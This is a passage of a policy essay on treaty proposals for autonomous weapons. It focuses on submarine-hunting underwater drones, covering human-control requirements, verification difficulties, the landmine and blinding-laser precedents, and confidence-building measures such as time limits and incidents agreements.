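Stop Killer Robots now supports a more selective treaty. In November 2026 it joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2026) in calling for a protocol that would prohibit certain autonomous weapons and regulate others. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the president of that month's conference expected the next two years of talks to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can regulate.

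The ICRC (2026) would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It would restrict the rest by type of target and by the duration, scale and area of their use.

Under the wording in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ban on targeting people would apply to weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and to those whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ICRC clearly doesn't mean this to cover attacks on crewed submarines, because the same paper lists warships among the objects that autonomous weapons could still attack. A lawyer might nonetheless argue that the sound of a submarine represents the hundred people inside it.

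Most of the ICRC's reasons for this ban don't apply to submarines. It worries that police would use such weapons on civilians and that terrorists would acquire them. It also finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which the weapons wouldn't seriously endanger civilians, or wounded or surrendering soldiers. The concern about wounded soldiers does apply, since the crew of a crippled submarine is in much the same position, but the proposed wording doesn't protect that crew.

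The working paper would also restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". A military submarine remains a military object, unlike a bus that carried soldiers in the morning and may be carrying commuters when the weapon strikes. The restriction makes sense for protecting civilians, but it does not protect the crews of neutral submarines.

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also calls for a ban on anti-personnel weapons. It warns that the GGE has become so focused on legal compliance that it risks downplaying the broader importance of meaningful human control. For the UUV, how much control a treaty requires, and when, matters far more than the rules on targets.

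### Can a submerged weapon have an off switch?

A UUV that is out of contact could easily comply with some proposed limits but not others. The 2021 wording in this table comes from the ICRC's original recommendations to governments.

| Proposed limit | Supported by | Could a silent UUV comply? |
|---|---|---|
| No targeting of people | ICRC | Yes, because it reacts to the sound of machinery |
| Only "military objectives by nature" | ICRC | Yes |
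| Use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | ICRC in 2021, as an example of a limit | Often in the deep ocean, but rarely in a strait or harbour |
| "Only a human can change" its targets and mission parameters | Human Rights Watch | Yes, if its software can't change them |
| The "ability to deactivate or neutralize" it | Human Rights Watch | Perhaps, if a timer counts |
| "Effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation" | ICRC in 2021 | No |

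The rule about changing targets is easy to meet because nobody can change the vehicle's targets once it is out of contact.

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would probably let a navy comply by fitting a timer, because it used "and/or" to join timely deactivation to mechanisms by which a weapon destroys or deactivates itself. If the draft had used only "and", the navy would also have needed a way to communicate with the vehicle. A timer alone can't stop the weapon if a ceasefire begins before the timer runs out.

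A delegate at the GGE, whose country the UN transcript does not identify, objected to a stricter phrase that would have required people to keep the capacity to "give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". The delegate thought this implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where a person has only seconds to react. A submerged UUV could not meet the requirement either, because the navy would have no link to it.

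A weapon's inability to comply with a rule is a weak objection to the rule, since the purpose may be to keep such weapons out of use. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that doesn't allow meaningful human control. If control has to continue after launch, that prohibition would cover the UUV, even though its target is a military object in a nearly empty ocean.

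The argument that control can end at launch is reasonable for missions of a few hours, but not for missions of several weeks. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) argues instead that control is required because nobody can be meaningfully accountable without it. That seems too strong, since a commander can be to blame for a reckless launch. A better reason for requiring control is the need to respond to changes after launch.

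A navy could meet even the strict wording by keeping the UUV within acoustic range of a crewed vessel, but this would put a crew back in danger and rule out long missions far from other forces.

### Voluntary guidance, or no new rules

France and Germany once proposed a political declaration on human control, with a non-binding code of conduct. Klare reports that some people considered this the best available option because a total ban might be unachievable. Critics said the proposal would not stop an arms race and would let some states field dangerous, unpredictable weapons. Both governments have since become willing to negotiate binding rules.

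A voluntary code can be as demanding as a treaty, though countries would face fewer consequences for ignoring it. The one Klare describes could have required countries to test weapons transparently before deployment and to keep enough human oversight to disable a weapon that malfunctions. A silent UUV could pass the ICRC's rules on targets but would fail the oversight requirement.

The United States launched another voluntary text in 2023, a political declaration on the military use of AI that more than 50 countries endorsed. It calls for safeguards against failures, for example the ability to deactivate a system. A navy could presumably choose a different safeguard, such as a timer.

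In March 2026 American delegates refused to accept the term "human control" at the GGE. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, they proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. A commander can show good faith and care before launching the UUV by studying the area and the test results, but "control" suggests that the commander can still affect what the weapon does. Many delegations rejected the American phrase as too weak.

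Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough, ThePrint reports. The argument has some force, since a treaty that only restated existing law would add little. Some delegations also object that the term "human control" doesn't appear in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that delegates should ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century, whether or not the law already uses the term.

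Humanitarian law has a more basic limitation in the submarine case because it doesn't try to prevent a lawful attack from provoking a nuclear one. The proposed two-tier treaty mostly has the same gap, since its supporters also focus on protecting civilians. Anyone worried mainly about nuclear war needs either a broad ban or separate rules about submarines.

### Would a ban fail?

The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman have argued that a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't work. One general argument against a ban is that software is hard to inspect. A navy could show inspectors a UUV that needs a person's approval to attack, then remove that requirement with an update the next day. Since every government knows this, each may expect its rivals to cheat and decide to cheat too.

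Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with nuclear arms control. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. There is no comparable measurement for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive.

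Inspectors could check some physical facts about a UUV, such as its size or whether it contains explosives, so a ban on all armed UUVs above a certain length would be easier to verify than a ban on autonomous ones. Even so, a navy might replace a UUV's sensors with a warhead a week after an inspection. The broader ban would also prohibit vehicles that a person controls, which would give navies even more reason to reject it.

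Simmons-Edler and colleagues are pessimistic about a ban for a different reason. They would prefer that nobody developed these weapons, but they think it is increasingly too late to discuss full bans, because the major military powers have already committed to autonomy. They also call restrictions on AI hardware and software futile. They recommend more openness instead, including detailed public reports on what the weapons can do, and watchdogs in the command centres that control them. A watchdog could be quite useful in the submarine case, because people make all their decisions about a silent UUV before it leaves. Navies would be very unlikely to admit a foreign inspector, but a parliament could appoint someone with a security clearance.

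The danger of cheating also depends on what the cheat would gain. If one navy secretly built autonomous submarine hunters, a rival that had obeyed the ban could not threaten the first navy's submarines in the same way. But the rival could still protect its own submarines with decoys and sensors, which a ban would allow. It would be much better off than a country that gave up its missile defences and then discovered that its enemy had kept its missiles.

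Testing could expose a navy that was cheating on a ban, because it takes thousands of contacts to show that false alarms are rare. But the navy could do this testing openly by sending out vehicles that need human approval to attack and recording which contacts the software would have attacked on its own. By the time war began, it would know how well the forbidden mode worked.

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in 2013. States would keep secure records showing that a person had approved each attack. They would also compute a "hash" of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. An outside body could later ask for the record and check it against the code, without having seen any secrets beforehand. A government that admitted sinking a submarine would then have to produce evidence that a person had chosen the target. The scheme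 wouldn't work against a government that denied the attack, which is a serious weakness when the weapon is unmarked and has blown itself up.

Despite these difficulties, a ban without reliable inspections could still discourage law-abiding navies from using such weapons, and discourage countries from exporting them or boasting about them. It would do least to reassure a government that feared for its nuclear submarines, because that government would have to trust that its rival's software complied with the ban.

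### Blinding lasers and landmines

Supporters of a treaty often answer the verification argument with examples of bans that have worked without much inspection. The ICRC points to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which governments adopted in 1995, before such weapons were common on the battlefield. The protocol prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It has no inspections, yet the United States, Russia and China all joined, and there is little evidence that any army has used such weapons on a large scale since.

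The comparison fits submarines better than drones in one respect. Autonomous drones may already be choosing targets in Ukraine, but nobody has publicly documented an autonomous attack on a nuclear-powered submarine, so governments could still act before anyone depends on the weapon. The protocol also didn't ban lasers in general, so armies kept their laser rangefinders. A treaty could similarly ban one use of autonomy and allow the rest.

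But armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, because they had many other ways to disable a soldier. An uncrewed weapon that could find and sink submarines would be far more valuable, especially to a navy that is weaker under water. Violations of a laser ban are also easier to recognise. A blinded soldier can describe the attack and a doctor can examine the injury, but a submarine's wreck looks the same whether a person or a program selected it as the target.

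Anti-personnel landmines are a better test of whether states will give up a useful weapon. In 1996 CCW members agreed only to restrict them, so supporters of a ban negotiated a separate treaty, which they signed in Ottawa in 1997. More than 160 states have joined, and they have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Mines are cheap and easy to hide, so the treaty's record is decent evidence that a ban can change behaviour even if some cheating would go unnoticed.

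Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could also try to get around the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that have expressed support for binding rules. It points out that under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the members, 65 or more, can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, and that countries outside the CCW could take part. But adopting a protocol is harder than calling a conference, and no state could be forced to join the protocol.

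Of the six countries that operate nuclear-powered submarines, only Britain and France joined the Ottawa treaty. The United States, Russia, China and India did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons with the same members might save many lives on land without covering the most dangerous submarine encounters.

The campaign against landmines also relied on the suffering of civilians, including children, long after wars had ended. A UUV in the deep ocean will produce few such victims. More recently, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. A country with a weaker navy might likewise leave a treaty banning UUVs if it considered them its best defence.

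The Ottawa treaty's definition covers mines that explode through the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, but it allows mines meant for vehicles, even though vehicles have people in them. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people uses the same words, so it would likewise not cover a UUV that attacks a crewed submarine.

### Rules for submarines

Governments could agree on narrower measures aimed at the nuclear danger, several of them adapted from proposals made for other purposes. The ICRC wants limits on how long autonomous weapons operate, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues want countries to disclose their deployments. In a 2021 paper for the think tank CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested areas off limits to autonomous systems and an agreement on incidents between them. During the Cold War, arms-control specialists also discussed sanctuaries for ballistic-missile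 submarines. Applying these ideas to one-way UUVs is an inference, as is the proposal to exclude such submarines from target profiles.

| Measure | How a rival could check it | What secrecy it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude ballistic-missile submarines from target profiles | Hardly at all before an attack; partly afterwards, with a hash | Which submarines the navy has recorded, if it reveals the profile |
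| Stay out of their patrol areas | By watching its own area for intruders | Roughly where the protected submarines are |
| Disarm after a fixed time | By testing sample vehicles or examining recovered ones | How long an enemy has to wait |
| Announce deployments | By satellite for some departures; nobody can count the vehicles at sea | That vehicles are out, and perhaps where |
| Agree on rules for incidents | By recording its own encounters | That it detected a vehicle, and where |

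A navy could exclude ballistic-missile submarines from its targets without waiting for a treaty, and it has a strong interest in not starting a nuclear war by mistake. The safer method is to let the UUV attack only when a sound closely matches a known attack submarine. If engineers instead gave it a list of submarines to avoid, it might attack a ballistic-missile submarine whose sound nobody had recorded.

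In the earlier example, with 30 attack submarines and 10 ballistic-missile submarines, one in 28 of the submarines labelled as attack submarines actually carried ballistic missiles. Suppose engineers make the software so strict that it recognises only half of the attack submarines but mislabels just 1% of the others. It will then label 15 attack submarines correctly and, on average, 0.1 ballistic-missile submarines wrongly, or about one in 151. The navy would give up nearly half of its chances to attack in return for a much lower risk of a disaster. (The numbers are invented, and no setting would help with the American submarines that have the same hull but carry conventional missiles.)

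A rival couldn't confirm that the exclusion was in the software. The navy could give the rival a hash of the target profile before a war, then reveal the profile after a mistaken attack to show that it had meant to spare the submarine. That might calm a government deciding how to retaliate, but the hash wouldn't prove which profile the destroyed vehicle was using. An enemy might also make its attack submarines sound like the protected ones.

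Closed areas require the vehicle to navigate accurately, but its software doesn't have to identify anything. They would suit a country that keeps its missile submarines near home, as China does. It could watch the area with its own sensors and would probably notice if many UUVs entered. Countries whose submarines patrol the open ocean would give up much more secrecy. In the earlier search example, 100 UUVs had about a 2% chance per day of finding a submarine somewhere in 5 million square kilometres. If the submarine's government declared a sanctuary of 500,000 square kilometres, a country that broke the agreement would know where to search, and the daily chance would rise to about 17%. Attack submarines could hide in the sanctuary too, so the other side might refuse to respect it in a war.

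Time limits are the easiest of these measures to check and among those that reveal the fewest secrets. They directly address the problem of a UUV that keeps fighting after a ceasefire. The CCW's 1996 rules for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery provide a precedent. No more than 10% of these mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If 100 UUVs only just met the same standard, about ten could still be dangerous after 30 days. After 120 days, the chance that at least one was still dangerous would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, assuming independent failures.

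Those periods are too long for a ceasefire between nuclear powers, so a UUV would need a stricter standard. The UUV could disarm by means of a battery that runs down or a part that dissolves in seawater, and inspectors could test either more confidently than software. The navy would mainly lose range, because a vehicle that must disarm after five days can't spend three weeks hunting.

Notification would work best with a time limit. At the start of a ceasefire, a government could announce that some of its vehicles were still out and that all would be harmless by a certain date, without revealing where they were. The enemy could then keep its submarines away from likely areas until that date. A rule requiring notice before every deployment would be much harder to accept, since surprise is a large part of the weapon's value.

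States could model an incidents agreement on the one the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It required warships to avoid dangerous manoeuvres and simulated attacks, and officers from the two navies met every year to discuss complaints. A version for UUVs might set a minimum distance from submarines and specify what a navy may do with an unmarked vehicle. But the officers of 1972 could usually see the other ship and call it on the radio. To complain about a UUV following its missile submarine, a navy would have to admit that the submarine had been there. The agreement might prevent a peacetime encounter from turning into a crisis, but it would do little to prevent a deliberate strike in a war.

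### What AI researchers could contribute

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that AI researchers should take a leading role in designing arms control. Diplomats know how to negotiate limits on missiles, but nobody has fully defined the new problems military AI creates, and the technical tools for checking an agreement don't exist yet. AI also changes faster than treaties do, so negotiators could spend years restricting a technique that engineers have already replaced.

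They accept that it may be too early for an AI arms-control treaty. In the meantime, governments could use confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of fixed limits. These measures suit the submarine case fairly well, since governments can notify each other and sign an incidents agreement without anyone having to inspect a neural network.

The paper's comparison between nuclear weapons and AI fits less well. The paper cites Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's observation that governments led the development of nuclear weapons while private companies are driving AI. That is true of the large models that mainly worry Fujimoto and Benz, but a UUV doesn't depend on them. It is also easier to count than a purely digital weapon because it needs a hull, a motor and a warhead.

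Researchers could still do useful work on classifiers that flag uncertain identifications, on tests for false alarms, and on records that survive the vehicle's destruction. Without access to navies' secret recordings, they could build public tests from simulated sounds and the noises of whales and merchant ships, but a classifier that passed these tests might fail against a quiet submarine.

The same research could make the weapon more attractive. A navy that can prove the UUV has a low false-alarm rate has a better case for letting it attack without approval. Researchers who want to reduce the danger would therefore need to work on the UUV's accuracy and on rules for when a navy may launch it and when it must disarm itself.
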